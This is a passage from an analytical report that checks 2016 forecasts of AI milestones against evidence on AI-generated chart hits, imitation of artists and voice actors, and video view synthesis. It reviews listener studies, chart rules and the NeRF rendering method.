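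Accounts of who composed the song conflict. The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026) says that two professional producers planned, wrote and edited it and used Suno for the vocals. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI-generated ballad conquers Melon chart* says that the producers wrote the lyrics and set the direction, and that AI created the melody, arrangement and vocals. The case resembles "I Run" if the first account is right, but if the second is right, software composed and performed the music of the most popular song on a national streaming service. In both accounts people wrote the lyrics, which seem to be what listeners in their thirties and forties liked most about the song.

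Australia's best-known case has less bearing on the milestone because it is a cover of a famous song, which cannot show that a system can compose a hit. Josh Fawaz's dance version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" used AI-generated vocals and drums and reached No. 2 on a chart of Australian singles, according to My Modern Met's *Australia Bans Fully AI-Generated Music From Its Official Song Charts* (2026).

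### Rules that keep AI songs off the charts

A song's absence from an official chart has been harder to interpret since the summer of 2026. On 29 July, the three major record companies and several independents proposed that charts accept a recording made with generative AI only if the AI service is authorised, people made a substantial part of the track, and nothing suggests manipulation of the streaming figures. IFPI then applied these principles to the charts it manages directly, including those for Southeast Asia and South Africa. IFPI was also working to extend them to more than 20 other charts, including the official German and Korean charts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *IFPI rolls out labels’ AI chart-eligibility rules across its global network*.

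Australia adopted its version quickly. ARIA (2026), the industry association that runs the Australian charts, excluded wholly AI-generated tracks from the chart dated 31 August and gave itself the power to remove songs retrospectively. Songs that use AI in a supporting role remain eligible.

These rules exclude the songs that would best satisfy the milestone, because the more of a song an AI system makes, the less likely the song is to be eligible, however many people play it. In a country with such a rule, raw streaming figures are better evidence than the official chart.

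Billboard does not appear to have adopted a general rule of this kind. Saving Country Music's *Billboard Must Address AI on the Charts NOW* complains that Billboard only discusses the problem, and "Rubberz" stayed on the Hot 100 after the evidence against it came out. A complaint can still keep a song off the chart, as happened with "I Run". If Billboard does adopt the labels' principles, a fully generated song could not reach the top 40 even if it had the audience, so the chart could no longer show that AI can make a song good enough.

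The rules give musicians another reason to hide their use of AI, and many already do. Kielty (2026), in *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds*, reports that people submitted about a third of AI-generated or AI-assisted tracks as human-made. "Rubberz" was discovered because its style was so unlike the artist's own and another producer investigated. A less conspicuous song could already have reached the top 40 without anyone noticing the use of AI. This is speculation, but the lack of a known case doesn't prove that none exists.

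### Is No. 58 good enough?

"Rubberz" fell 18 places short of the top 40, and quality is only one possible reason. Free streams count for less than paid ones on the Hot 100, which puts songs that people find through social media at some disadvantage. YouTube data did not count at all during the song's run, because YouTube had withdrawn from Billboard's calculations and will not return until January 2027. Established hits are also hard to dislodge. Michigan Public (2025) describes a "doom loop" in which streaming services keep recommending songs that people have already played. With a larger label, more radio play or a week with less competition, the same recording might well have gone higher.

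But the song may also have charted higher than it deserved. Arguments about its origin gave people a reason to listen, and Stereogum's reviewer thought it "genuinely terrible". The Hot 100 has included other oddities, such as a 34-second song from *A Minecraft Movie* that entered it in April 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025). Artificial streams are another concern with AI music. Thubron cites an estimate by the streaming service Deezer that seven in ten plays of AI-generated tracks on its platform were fraudulent, though nobody appears to have shown this for "Rubberz".

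Novelty does not explain the timing well. Songs that people play once out of curiosity usually peak early and fall, but "Rubberz" climbed for seven weeks while its makers insisted it was human work. A critic's dislike does not count against the song either, because the milestone's standard is what reaches the chart, and plenty of human songs reach the top 40 despite terrible reviews.

A more serious objection is that generators may hardly ever make a hit, and the public finds the rare exceptions. At 7 million songs a day, Suno alone would produce about 2.5 billion a year, and only a handful of AI songs have charted anywhere. A hit found this way would still satisfy the wording, which does not rule out selection. A rich laboratory could also generate a million songs, play them to test audiences and release the best, all within the year that the definition of "feasible" allows.

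Treblo, the company behind "Rubberz", employs four people, according to Gazetteer SF, while the survey asked about the best-resourced laboratories in the world. If Treblo's model can produce a song that reaches No. 58 with the help of a moderately famous rapper, a leading laboratory could probably produce one good enough for No. 40. The Korean ballad supports this, because it beat professional competition without a star's name. So do blind listening tests, in which most people fail to tell AI songs from human ones.

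### The dates

Under the strict reading, the milestone has not been shown to be met, because "Rubberz" charted too low and there is too little proof of how it was made.

Under the lenient reading, the milestone was met in August 2026, when Treblo's statements made it likely that a song already at No. 58 was made wholly or mostly by AI.

| Reading | Date | Against the respondent median (May 2026) | Against the aggregate median (October 2027) |
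|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Not shown | At least 7 months later | Still open |
| Lenient | August 2026 | About 3 months later | About 14 months earlier |

The lenient date could reasonably be several months earlier or later. Someone who thinks the voice was the hard part might choose autumn 2025, when "I Run" reached No. 11 on Spotify's US chart, while someone unconvinced by "Rubberz" might wait for the Korean No. 1 in November 2026. All three dates are well before the aggregate median, so that forecast was too late on the lenient reading. The respondent median falls within their range. "Rubberz" came out while the ten-year forecasts were coming due, but the evidence of how it was made appeared about five weeks after the last deadline.

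## Can AI make a song that passes for a particular artist's?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test in which fans of a particular singer tried to tell her new songs from AI-generated ones. Researchers have tested parts of the problem by asking listeners whether a song is AI-generated, or whether a synthetic singing voice belongs to a certain singer. The results are good enough that a leading laboratory might well be able to meet the milestone, but they leave real doubt about whether its songs would fool listeners who know the artist well.

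### The conditions in the wording

The item describes a song that experienced listeners cannot tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. Covers and remixes therefore don't count. The song has to match the artist's melodies, lyrics and production as well as the voice. The item does not define "experienced", but people who know Swift's music well seem the right judges for that example. In a two-way choice, they must do no better than chance.

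The wording also makes the task easier in other ways. Any artist is allowed, so a laboratory could choose one with a heavily processed voice and a uniform style. One successful song may be enough, and the laboratory could choose it from thousands of attempts. But "produce a song" suggests that the system has to write the song as well as sing it.

### A test that would settle it

Suppose a record label provides twenty finished songs by one artist that nobody outside the company has heard, so that fans won't already know them. A laboratory trains its system only on the artist's released music and uses it to generate twenty imitations. Fans then hear the songs in pairs, one real and one generated, at full length and equal volume, and say which is really by the artist.

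Asking fans which song is really by the artist tests whether a generated song passes both as human work and as that artist's work. A fan might notice a metallic edge in the voice and conclude that the song is AI-generated, or notice nothing artificial but think that the artist would never write such a line.

How well a cloned voice matches a particular person can differ from how well it passes as human. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a test of cloned speaking voices in which people judged the clone to be the same person about 80% of the time, but correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

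### How many choices are enough?

If listeners make n independent choices and get a share p of them right, the 95% interval for their true accuracy is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 choices and 50 correct answers, the interval runs from about 40% to 60%. An accuracy of 60% could mean that listeners recognise the real song in one pair out of five and guess at the rest, getting 20% right by recognition and another 40% by luck. Few people would call the songs indistinguishable if listeners could recognise the real one that often.

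| Choices | 95% interval if half are correct | Share of pairs that listeners might still recognise |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27% to 73% | Up to 46% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | Up to 20% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% | Up to 10% |
| 2,500 | 48% to 52% | Up to 4% |

Many studies use a weaker standard, concluding that listeners cannot tell the difference if their accuracy is not significantly different from 50%. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) notes that the usual significance tests are designed to detect a difference, so failing to find one does not show that there is none. With 100 choices, such a test would miss a true accuracy of 60% slightly more than half the time. A system is therefore more likely to pass in a small study than in a large one.

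A better approach is to choose a limit in advance, such as 55%, and require the whole interval to fall below it. That takes about 400 choices if listeners get exactly half right, and more if they do slightly better.

The formula also assumes that the choices are independent, which they are not when many people judge the same songs. If each pair gets m choices and the correlation between choices about the same pair is ρ, then n choices are worth only about

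n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose 40 fans each judge the same ten pairs, and the correlation between their choices on the same pair is a modest 0.05. Their 400 choices then carry about as much information as 136 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 42% and 58%. Adding songs helps more than adding fans, because a test with only one pair can show only whether that one song passes, however many people listen.

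### Can listeners tell that a song is AI-generated?

The most useful test of this question ran in June and July 2025. For *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit with songs by independent musicians from a 2019 collection. Each person heard two random pairs and two pairs that an audio model had rated as very similar. A fifth pair, included to catch inattentive listeners, combined the opening of Beethoven's Fifth with a song whose lyrics say that it is not human. The researchers kept 308 people who recognised the Beethoven and knew none of the other songs, which left 1,232 answers.

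Every pair contained exactly one AI song, but listeners could also answer "both", "neither" or "can't tell". Listeners picked a single song in 57% of their answers. Those picks were correct 53% of the time for random pairs, 66% for similar pairs and 75% for similar pairs with lyrics. If the other answers count as errors, listeners were right about 34% of the time overall.

The paper's conclusion that people cannot distinguish AI songs from human ones in random pairs is a little too strong, because the result comes from about 350 choices and is consistent with a true accuracy of up to 58%. The similar pairs matter more for the artist-imitation item, since a generated Taylor Swift song and a real one would be alike in genre, mood and voice. Flaws in the sound probably stand out more in similar pairs, because a listener comparing very different songs has trouble knowing which differences matter.

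Experience also helped. Other things being equal, people who had played an instrument for more than ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of a correct answer, compared with those who had played for less than a year. People who already knew about AI music services had about 2.4 times the odds of those who did not. Listeners who mentioned the voice, the sound or technical flaws in their comments were also more likely to be right.

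The 75% is limited evidence because it comes from at most ten pairs, so a few obvious fakes could have raised it. The AI songs were also made by ordinary users no later than February 2025, while a laboratory trying to pass the test would use a newer system and select its best output.

Other tests suggest that generators have improved quickly. In *SONICS* (2024), people heard 25-second clips and caught only 23% of the songs from one Udio model. That figure alone can mislead, because someone who calls every song human would miss every fake, however poor. *Melody or Machine* (2025) instead used blind comparisons between two songs, and some Riffusion and Udio songs scored higher for realism than human ones. In its Elo ratings, a system also used in chess, the newer Udio songs scored 1,093 and those from the *SONICS* collection 887. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means listeners would prefer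 the newer song about 77% of the time.

### The survey in which 97% failed

The most widely reported result comes from the streaming service Deezer (2025), which commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries in October 2025. Participants heard two AI songs and one real song and judged whether each was fully AI-generated. Deezer announced that 97% failed.

The announcement does not define failure. If passing meant judging all three songs correctly, someone guessing on each song separately would pass 12.5% of the time, and someone who knew that exactly one song was real would pass a third of the time by guessing. Only 3% passed, far below either figure. Unless many people answered "don't know", listeners must have heard a difference between the songs but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

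The choice of songs may explain this. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. The sample of listeners is large, but three songs are too few to support a general claim about AI music. Deezer also promotes its own AI-detection software in the same announcement, so it benefits if people believe that listeners can't recognize AI music by ear.

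For the artist-imitation item, the survey mainly shows that AI songs can fool members of the public who are not expecting a particular artist. A fan waiting for an artist's new album would have much more to compare the songs with.

### Tests with a particular composer

Imitating a composer's written music is easier than imitating a singer on a recording, because the software only has to produce notes. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) describes the later move from notes to audio as a major technical leap.

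In *Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026), 20 people with at least eleven years of training compared one piece by Beethoven with one generated piece. Nine correctly chose the Beethoven as the human work, nine chose the generated piece and two were unsure. The paper presents the even split as strong evidence that even experts can't distinguish the generated music from Beethoven's. The test is too small to establish this, because 18 choices are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 27% to 73%, and they all concern the same two pieces.

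*From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (Chang and Jing, 2026) describes a larger test with a living composer. The composer, one of the researchers, trained a small model on the melodies of 16 of his own vocal works. Seventy-one musically trained listeners then heard 18 melodies, some generated by the model, some revised by the composer from its output, and some written by him alone, and had to identify which kind each one was.

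Their 1,278 judgements were close to random. They correctly identified 45% of the human melodies, compared with 33% for guessing. The link between the true source and the answer was very weak, at 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was statistically significant because that many judgements are enough to detect even a small effect.

This result is encouraging for AI, but the 16-bar melodies had no words, singer or arrangement, which are most of what makes an artist recognisable. The listeners also had to say how each melody was made, not whether it sounded like this composer, so a melody quite unlike his could still have passed as human.

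### Copying a singer's voice

The voice is the most obvious part of a singer's identity, and software can copy it separately from the song. In singing voice conversion, one person records a performance and the software makes it sound like another singer. An encoder network extracts the words and pitch and discards as much of the original singer's identity as possible. A decoder, trained on recordings of the target singer, then rebuilds the performance in the target's voice.

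*The Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2023* (Huang, Violeta and colleagues, 2023) compared 24 submitted systems and two baselines. In the easier of the two tasks, each system had about 12 minutes of the target's singing to learn from, far less than any established artist has released. Listeners heard a real and a converted recording and judged whether the same person was singing. They rated the best systems about as natural as real singing, but the best score for matching the singer's identity was about 65%, against 80% for real recordings. Voice conversion software was already easy to get, and one open-source project had more than 15,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of its popularity.

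Two years later, the gap seemed to have closed. In *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results*, Violeta, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference in identity between real singing and five of the systems, with 480 ratings per system. But listeners accepted even real recordings as the target singer's only about 70% of the time. They didn't know the singers and had only three short samples to go by. Someone who has listened to the same singer for years would be much harder to fool.

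The 2025 task also made it easier to match the singer's identity. The systems had to change how a singer sang, for example from a plain to a breathy style, and the original recording was always by the target singer. They therefore had to preserve a voice rather than copy it onto someone else's performance. This makes the result weaker evidence for artist imitation than a comparison with 2023 suggests.

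Singing style remained a problem. The best systems scored about 70% on style, compared with 90% for real recordings, and about 3.7 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.9. They had the most trouble with breathiness, slides between notes and vibrato, which change from moment to moment. Fans are likely to know these habits well.

Software can find differences too. Desblancs, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues trained models that recognised real singers well but did worse with cloned versions of them (*From Real to Cloned Singer Identification*, 2024). Other researchers work on detecting AI-generated music in general, for which *MUSEBENCH* (2026) is a benchmark. Differences that only software can find probably do not count, because the example in the wording is about listeners. They would count if "indistinguishable" meant indistinguishable by any method.

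### Which parts of "Heart on My Sleeve" were AI?

The best-known imitation of a named artist is "Heart on My Sleeve", which an anonymous musician called Ghostwriter released in April 2023. It sounded like a duet between Drake and the Weeknd, neither of whom had taken part. It drew about 600,000 plays on Spotify and 15 million views on TikTok before the streaming services removed it. Many listeners assumed AI had made the whole song.

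AI did not make the viral "fake Drake" song entirely by itself. Its creator, Ghostwriter, later told Billboard that it was "my songwriting, my production and my voice", as quoted by RightsTech's *Ghostwriter, the Mastermind Behind the Viral Drake AI Song* (2023). MusicRadar's *Ghostwriter, the artist behind the viral AI 'fake Drake' song, speaks out* explains that he recorded the vocals himself and changed their sound with voice-modelling software. In September 2023 he uploaded a version without the AI vocals, apparently sung in his own voice, to make the song eligible for the Grammys, according to The FADER (2023). By then, the head of the Recording Academy, which runs the awards, had said that a human wrote the song, but he objected to the original because nobody had cleared the vocals.

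AI therefore contributed only the sound of two voices. A person supplied the words, tune, beat and phrasing, including whatever made the rapping resemble Drake's. The song does not meet the milestone, and its millions of views do not show that people who knew Drake's music mistook it for his.

In some earlier imitations, software helped compose the song and a person sang it, rather than a person composing and software supplying the voice. For "Drowned in the Sun", software analysed dozens of Nirvana songs to create a new one, which the singer of a Nirvana tribute band performed, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2023). A system that meets the milestone would have to both compose the song and supply the voice, well enough to convince fans.

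### Why companies don't demonstrate it

Commercial generators generally refuse requests that name an artist as a matter of policy, not because of a technical limit. Jukebox accepted artists' names in 2020. A developer can use standard techniques to train a generator with artists' names as labels, or to train it further on one artist's catalogue.

Companies have good legal reasons to avoid making songs that pass for a particular artist's. The three major record companies sued Suno and Udio in June 2024 for training on their recordings, and a public demonstration of a perfect fake Taylor Swift song would have given the record companies more evidence. Famous musicians run similar risks. In April 2024, Drake released a song with AI versions of the voices of Tupac Shakur and Snoop Dogg, then withdrew it after Shakur's estate objected.

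Licensing has since replaced some of this conflict. *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection* (2026) cites a partnership between Suno and Warner Music Group, and a Rolling Stone report on new Suno models built on a major label's catalogue. Together, a label and a generator company would have everything needed for the test described above, including unreleased songs and permission to copy the artist's voice. But neither would gain much from announcing that fans cannot tell the artist's songs from AI-generated ones.

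None of this affects whether AI can make such a song, but it makes the lack of a demonstration very weak evidence that AI can't, since no large company is publicly trying to pass off its songs as Taylor Swift's.

### Not shown on either reading

Under the strict reading, no one has shown that AI has reached this milestone. That would take a test in which listeners who know a particular artist's work judge a complete new song meant to pass for that artist's, and no such test has been published.

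The lenient reading is harder to judge. Generators can make complete songs that often pass as human, voice conversion can bring the singing close to a chosen singer's, and training on one artist's catalogue is routine. A laboratory could also use panels of fans to pick its best song. A leading laboratory could plausibly already meet the milestone as worded.

But under the lenient reading, tests with ordinary listeners count only if experts would probably do little better, and Figueiredo and colleagues found that experienced musicians did considerably better. Listeners in that study also did best with similar songs that had lyrics, the situation a fan would face. Newer generators may have removed this advantage, but nobody has published a comparable test of them. The lenient verdict is therefore also "not shown".

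Someone who gives more weight to selection and recent progress could date the milestone to December 2025, when *Melody or Machine* reported that some generated songs scored higher for realism than human ones. The forecasts would then look considerably better, because that date is five months before the respondent median and within the ten-year period. Under the verdict adopted here, the respondent median of May 2026 was at least seven months too early, and the aggregate median of March 2027 is still three months away.

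## Can synthetic speech pass for a voice actor?

The best synthetic voices can already pass for professional voice actors in short clips played to members of the public. But to meet the milestone, software must read a written passage so well that an expert listener cannot tell the recording from a voice actor's. Listeners tend to be better at detecting synthetic speech in longer clips, and experts have heard a clear difference when the text calls for acting. Whether the milestone has been met depends on how much weight these two findings deserve.

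### A passage, a performance and an expert

A system that reads single sentences perfectly well may still fail on a passage. One plausible melody is enough for a sentence, but over several paragraphs a reader has to vary the pace, pause where the subject changes and stress whatever is new. A passage also gives the listener more chances to catch a mistake. If someone has a chance q of noticing something wrong in any one sentence, and the sentences are independent, the chance of noticing something in s sentences is

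1 − (1 − q)<sup>s</sup>

With a 5% chance per sentence, that comes to 64% over 20 sentences.

Synthetic speech has to be more expressive to pass for a voice actor than for an ordinary reader, because an actor can make a character sound frightened or sarcastic from a hint in the text, which most people reading aloud cannot do. But it needs fewer of the coughs, hesitations and room noises that help listeners recognise a real person, because actors record in quiet studios and rarely stumble.

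The item does not define "expert listener". Voice directors, audiobook producers and sound engineers seem like the natural candidates, because they know how actors breathe and how edited speech sounds. As with the artist-imitation item, detection software probably does not count.

### How machines learned to read aloud

When researchers answered the survey in 2016, the best commercial voices still came from joining pieces of recorded speech. This technique, called unit selection, draws on tens of hours of recordings of one person. The first Siri and Alexa voices used it, according to King's *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026).

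The neural systems that replaced it usually work in three steps. A front end turns the text into plain words, so "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety-nine". An acoustic model then predicts a mel spectrogram, a map of the sound's energy in each frequency band over time. Finally, a neural network called a vocoder turns the map into sound. Google's Tacotron 2, from 2017, is a well-known example.

People can read the same text in many ways, but early acoustic models gave only one prediction for each text, which tended towards the average of the readings. Suppose an actor reads "I like apples" three times and each time stresses a different word by raising its pitch by 30 hertz. The average raises all three words by 10 hertz, which sounds flat and matches none of the actor's readings. As King explains, averaging also blurs the spectrogram, which makes the voice muffled or buzzy.

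Newer systems learn the range of possible ways to read a line and pick one at random. The most important current method, also used in MusicGen, is a language model that predicts compressed audio codes, or tokens, one after another. If the sequence starts with a few seconds of someone's speech, the model continues in that person's voice. Cloning a voice no longer requires hours of studio recordings, though training the model may take 10,000 to 100,000 hours of speech from many people.

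Random sampling makes the speech livelier but causes mistakes that older systems did not make, such as skipped or repeated words. Many new systems have little or no front end, so they may read "Wed 1st" as "wed first". These mistakes would immediately reveal that a recording is synthetic, but a laboratory could catch most of them by transcribing each recording, then regenerate the bad ones.

### Why equal ratings are not enough

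Researchers usually measure synthetic speech by its mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings of how natural each clip sounds from 1 to 5. In a comparative version, listeners hear two recordings of the same sentence and rate how much better or worse one is than the other, often from −3 to 3. An average of zero means no overall preference.

Early claims that synthetic speech had matched human speech relied on such ratings. Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in 2017, against 4.58 for professional recordings. In 2022 Microsoft's NaturalSpeech came within 0.01 points of human recordings in a comparative test. In 2024 Microsoft claimed that voices cloned by VALL-E 2 also matched human speech.

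These tests used single sentences or short clips, lasting at most ten seconds in the NaturalSpeech test and four to ten seconds in VALL-E 2's best-known test. Both sets of recordings came from LibriVox, where volunteers read out-of-copyright books, so matching them does not mean matching a voice actor.

Synthetic and human speech can also get equal average ratings when everyone can hear a difference between them. Suppose each synthetic clip gains a point for sounding cleaner than the human one and loses a point for a faint metallic edge. The averages are equal, but anyone who notices the edge can identify every synthetic clip. Similarly, Tacotron 2's average rating was almost the same as that of the human recordings, but when listeners compared the two directly, they preferred the human ones by 0.27 points, a small but statistically significant margin.

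A more direct method is to ask listeners whether each clip is human or synthetic. *The State Of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) did this with 135 native speakers of American English, who wore headphones and knew which flaws to listen for. People sometimes mistake real recordings for synthetic ones, so a perfect system would pass as human only as often as real recordings do.

StyleTTS 2 had reported that listeners preferred the system's speech to the original recordings by 0.28 points. In the new test, the system's speech passed as human 61% of the time on the same collection, compared with 78% for the real recordings.

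The most useful part of the experiment for the voice-actor milestone used expressive, conversational speech by two professional voice actors. The systems cloned their voices, and listeners also rated the quality of the clips on a 100-point scale.

| Source of the speech | Quality rating | Passed as human |
|---|---|---|
| PlayHT (commercial) | 85.4 | 71.5% |
| Voice actors | 74.8 | 70.7% |
| ElevenLabs (commercial) | 80.4 | 69.9% |
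| F5-TTS (open) | 70.8 | 50.3% |
| XTTS (open) | 76.6 | 41.8% |

XTTS got a better rating than the voice actors but passed as human much less often. The two commercial systems passed as often as the actors did. In a follow-up, 15 listeners heard a digital-sounding voice in 36% of cases for the open systems, compared with 9% for the commercial systems and 7% for the real recordings.

Listeners can also hear differences that their human-or-machine answers don't reflect. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), listeners did worse than chance at identifying synthetic speech, yet they rated real recordings highest, partly synthetic ones lower, and fully synthetic ones lowest. They evidently heard a difference that they did not know how to interpret, though an expert might.

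### How often do people recognise a clone?

Two other experiments from 2025 used voices from ElevenLabs. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people and tested 300 listeners with clips that averaged about five seconds. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, cloned the voices of 40 people and played single sentences to two groups of 50 listeners.

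If h is the share of real clips that listeners call human, and s is the share of synthetic clips that they call human, their accuracy on an equal mix of the two is

(h + 1 − s) / 2

This puts the results on the same scale, with 50% as chance.

| Experiment | Real clips called human | Clones called human | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 67% | 39% | 64% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first group | 62% | 58% | 52% |
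| Lavan and colleagues, second group | 72% | 70% | 51% |
| Varadhan and colleagues, ElevenLabs | 71% | 70% | 50% |
| Varadhan and colleagues, PlayHT | 71% | 71% | 50% |

The choice of recordings probably explains much of the difference between the first row and the others. Lavan and colleagues used only read sentences and removed breaths and background noise from both the real and the cloned clips. Barrington and colleagues also included people answering questions in their own words. All their listeners recognised six of the real recordings as real, five of which were unscripted, and these contained background noise, mouth clicks and words such as "um". In a small follow-up, median accuracy was 77% for unscripted speech but 57% for scripted speech, which is closer to what the milestone requires.

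The type of synthetic voice also matters. Lavan and colleagues also tested invented voices that did not copy a particular person. Listeners took these for human only 41% of the time, compared with 81% for real voices in the same test. A laboratory attempting the milestone could avoid this problem by cloning a professional's voice.

Older systems were somewhat easier to recognise. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* describes a large experiment in English and Mandarin in which people detected about 73% of fakes. Hearing examples beforehand helped them only slightly.

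The results from 2026 are mixed. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people judged 16 clips of scam calls and were right only 37.5% of the time. With so few clips, a handful of misleading ones can pull the score well below chance, so this result does not show that synthetic voices have become more convincing than real ones.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test for the software. Three listeners heard a real clip and a clone saying the same words, and tried to pick the real one. They picked the clone in 27% or 36% of pairs for Qwen3-TTS, depending on its setup, and in at most 9% for three other open systems. Listeners would pick a perfect clone 50% of the time, so even the best of these systems fell well short.

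The real clips came from recorded meetings, however, and all three listeners said background sounds helped them. Two also noticed breathing and microphone noise that the clones lacked. A studio recording would contain much less of this. The listeners' other clues are more relevant to the milestone: the clones kept too steady a pace, and two listeners found them emotionally flat in a set of acted dialogues.

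Synthetic voices do worse in conversation than in reading aloud. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports 2,968 judgements of spoken dialogues, in which none of the nine systems passed for human. But conversation also requires a system to decide what to say and when to say it.

### Long readings and acting

Researchers often test long synthetic readings for accuracy instead of asking people whether they sound human. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with texts of 200 to 2,000 words, the longest of which would take a person roughly 13 minutes to read aloud. Speech-recognition software transcribed the audio, and the best version had an error rate of under 2%. The system therefore reads nearly all the words correctly, but a dull reading could have an equally low error rate.

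*Emilia2* (2026) presents a large collection of speech for training and includes a listening test of samples up to five minutes long. Two models trained on the collection scored between 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness. They scored lower, between 3.4 and 3.7, for following instructions about how to speak.

The same experiments show why producing a long recording sentence by sentence is not enough. Generating Chinese speech in short chunks reduced one model's transcription errors from 8.6% to 1.7%, because the model was less likely to lose its place. But chunking made the speech less natural in both languages and for both models, by up to 0.75 points, because pace and intonation do not carry over from one chunk to the next.

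Besides maintaining continuity, an audiobook narrator may have to voice a dozen characters, return to a neutral voice between their lines, and change the delivery because the next clause says that someone whispered. *Audiobook-CC* (2025) argues that most systems that can handle long texts were designed for podcasts and gave producers too little control for audiobooks. For *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025), Michel, Epure and Cerisara collected 5,300 hours of character dialogue from audiobooks, labelled with cues such as "he whispered softly". Systems varied widely in how expressively they read such lines, but training on the collection improved their readings.

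### When experts listen

The closest match to the survey's wording is a small test in *MultiVox* (2025), a benchmark for voice assistants. Professional voice actors recorded questions, and two systems generated speech for the same questions. Ten expert annotators then rated the recordings from 1 to 5.

| Source of the speech | Naturalness | Conveying the intended emotion or other cue |
|---|---|---|
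| Voice actors | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| ElevenLabs | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| CosyVoice (open) | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Members of the public could not tell ElevenLabs' clones from voice actors in the experiment by Varadhan and colleagues, but the experts clearly preferred the actors. Their expertise may explain the difference, but so may the material. The questions were chosen for cues such as emotion and background noise, and a system that ignored the cue would sound wrong even with a perfect voice. The experts also gave ratings and did not have to say which recordings were human. The expert test is good evidence that 2025 software could not act like a professional, but it does not show whether experts could tell a clone from an actor in plain narration.

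### From "unmet" in 2023 to a close call

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander judged that AI had not reached this milestone. Patrick Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts separately that year and reached the same verdict. Alexander had shortened the item to a recording "indistinguishable from a human", leaving out the comparison with a voice actor and the expert listener. The best voice clones of 2025 would probably meet that easier standard, at least in short clips.

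The milestone has still not been shown to be met under the full wording and the strict reading. None of these experiments tested whether expert listeners could tell a synthetic reading of a whole passage from a professional's, and the one that used both experts and voice actors found a large gap.

The lenient reading depends on whether experts would be much better than the public at recognising synthetic speech in an ordinary passage. They might be, since experienced musicians were much better than other people at recognising AI songs. But ordinary listeners also beat chance when those songs were similar, whereas Varadhan and colleagues' listeners did no better than chance with commercial clones of voice actors. Those listeners even knew which flaws to look for. A leading laboratory could also train a system on hundreds of hours of one actor's work, generate many versions of a passage and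 have a director choose the best.

That makes it likely, though far from certain, that a leading laboratory could meet the wording with a page of plain narration. The lenient date is therefore August 2025, when Varadhan and colleagues published their results. Anyone who thinks the passage should include acted dialogue has good reason to answer "not shown" here too.

| Reading | Date | Against the aggregate median (May 2025) | Against the respondent median (May 2026) |
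|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Not shown | At least 19 months later | At least 7 months later |
| Lenient | August 2025 | About 3 months later | About 9 months earlier |

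## Can AI turn a short video into a view from a new path?

Software can build a detailed 3D model of a house from ordinary images and use it to make a realistic video along a route that nobody filmed. The video looks best where the original camera recorded the same surfaces from nearby, and it usually gets worse as the new route moves away from the original. Generative video models can fill the gaps with plausible detail, but some of it is made up, so whether AI has met the milestone depends partly on how much invented detail is acceptable in "the same scene".

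### A video, not a photograph

Grace and colleagues' survey item requires AI to build a 3D model from a short video, then produce a realistic video "from a substantially different angle", such as another route through a house.

One published scoring of the 2016 forecasts shortened this milestone to "Generate video from a photograph", which is a different task. A photograph shows a scene from a single point, so a system that animates it has to guess whatever the camera couldn't see, and any plausible guess will do. The original task starts from a video, which shows most objects from enough points to work out where they are. Anyone can then compare the new video with the real scene.

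The main difficulty is that the frames of a short video all come from one path, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. One minute of video at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 images, which is more than most methods need. But if the camera moves down a hallway pointing straight ahead, those images will show very little of the wall behind the camera.

### How a radiance field works

Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF*, introduced the method behind most of the later progress. It has three steps.

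First, a program works out where the camera was for each image. It finds recognisable points, such as the corner of a picture frame, and matches them across many images. It then calculates which camera positions and 3D point positions best explain where the points appear in the images.

Next, the method fits a radiance field, a function that gives a colour and a density for every point in the scene. Empty air has a density near zero, and a wall has a high one. In NeRF, the function is a neural network. Density depends only on position, because a wall stays where it is when the viewer moves. Colour can also depend on viewing direction, which allows for reflections.

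The last step is rendering. For each pixel of the new image, the software follows a ray from the virtual camera into the scene, samples N points along it and adds up their colours:

C = T<sub>1</sub>α<sub>1</sub>c<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub>α<sub>2</sub>c<sub>2</sub> + … + T<sub>N</sub>α<sub>N</sub>c<sub>N</sub>

Here c<sub>i</sub> is the colour at point i, and α<sub>i</sub> is the share of the light that the material there blocks. It depends on the density σ<sub>i</sub> and the distance δ<sub>i</sub> to the next point:

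α<sub>i</sub> = 1 − e<sup>−σ<sub>i</sub>δ<sub>i</sub></sup>

T<sub>i</sub> is the share of light that gets past everything in front of point i:

T<sub>i</sub> = (1 − α<sub>1</sub>)(1 − α<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − α<sub>i−1</sub>)

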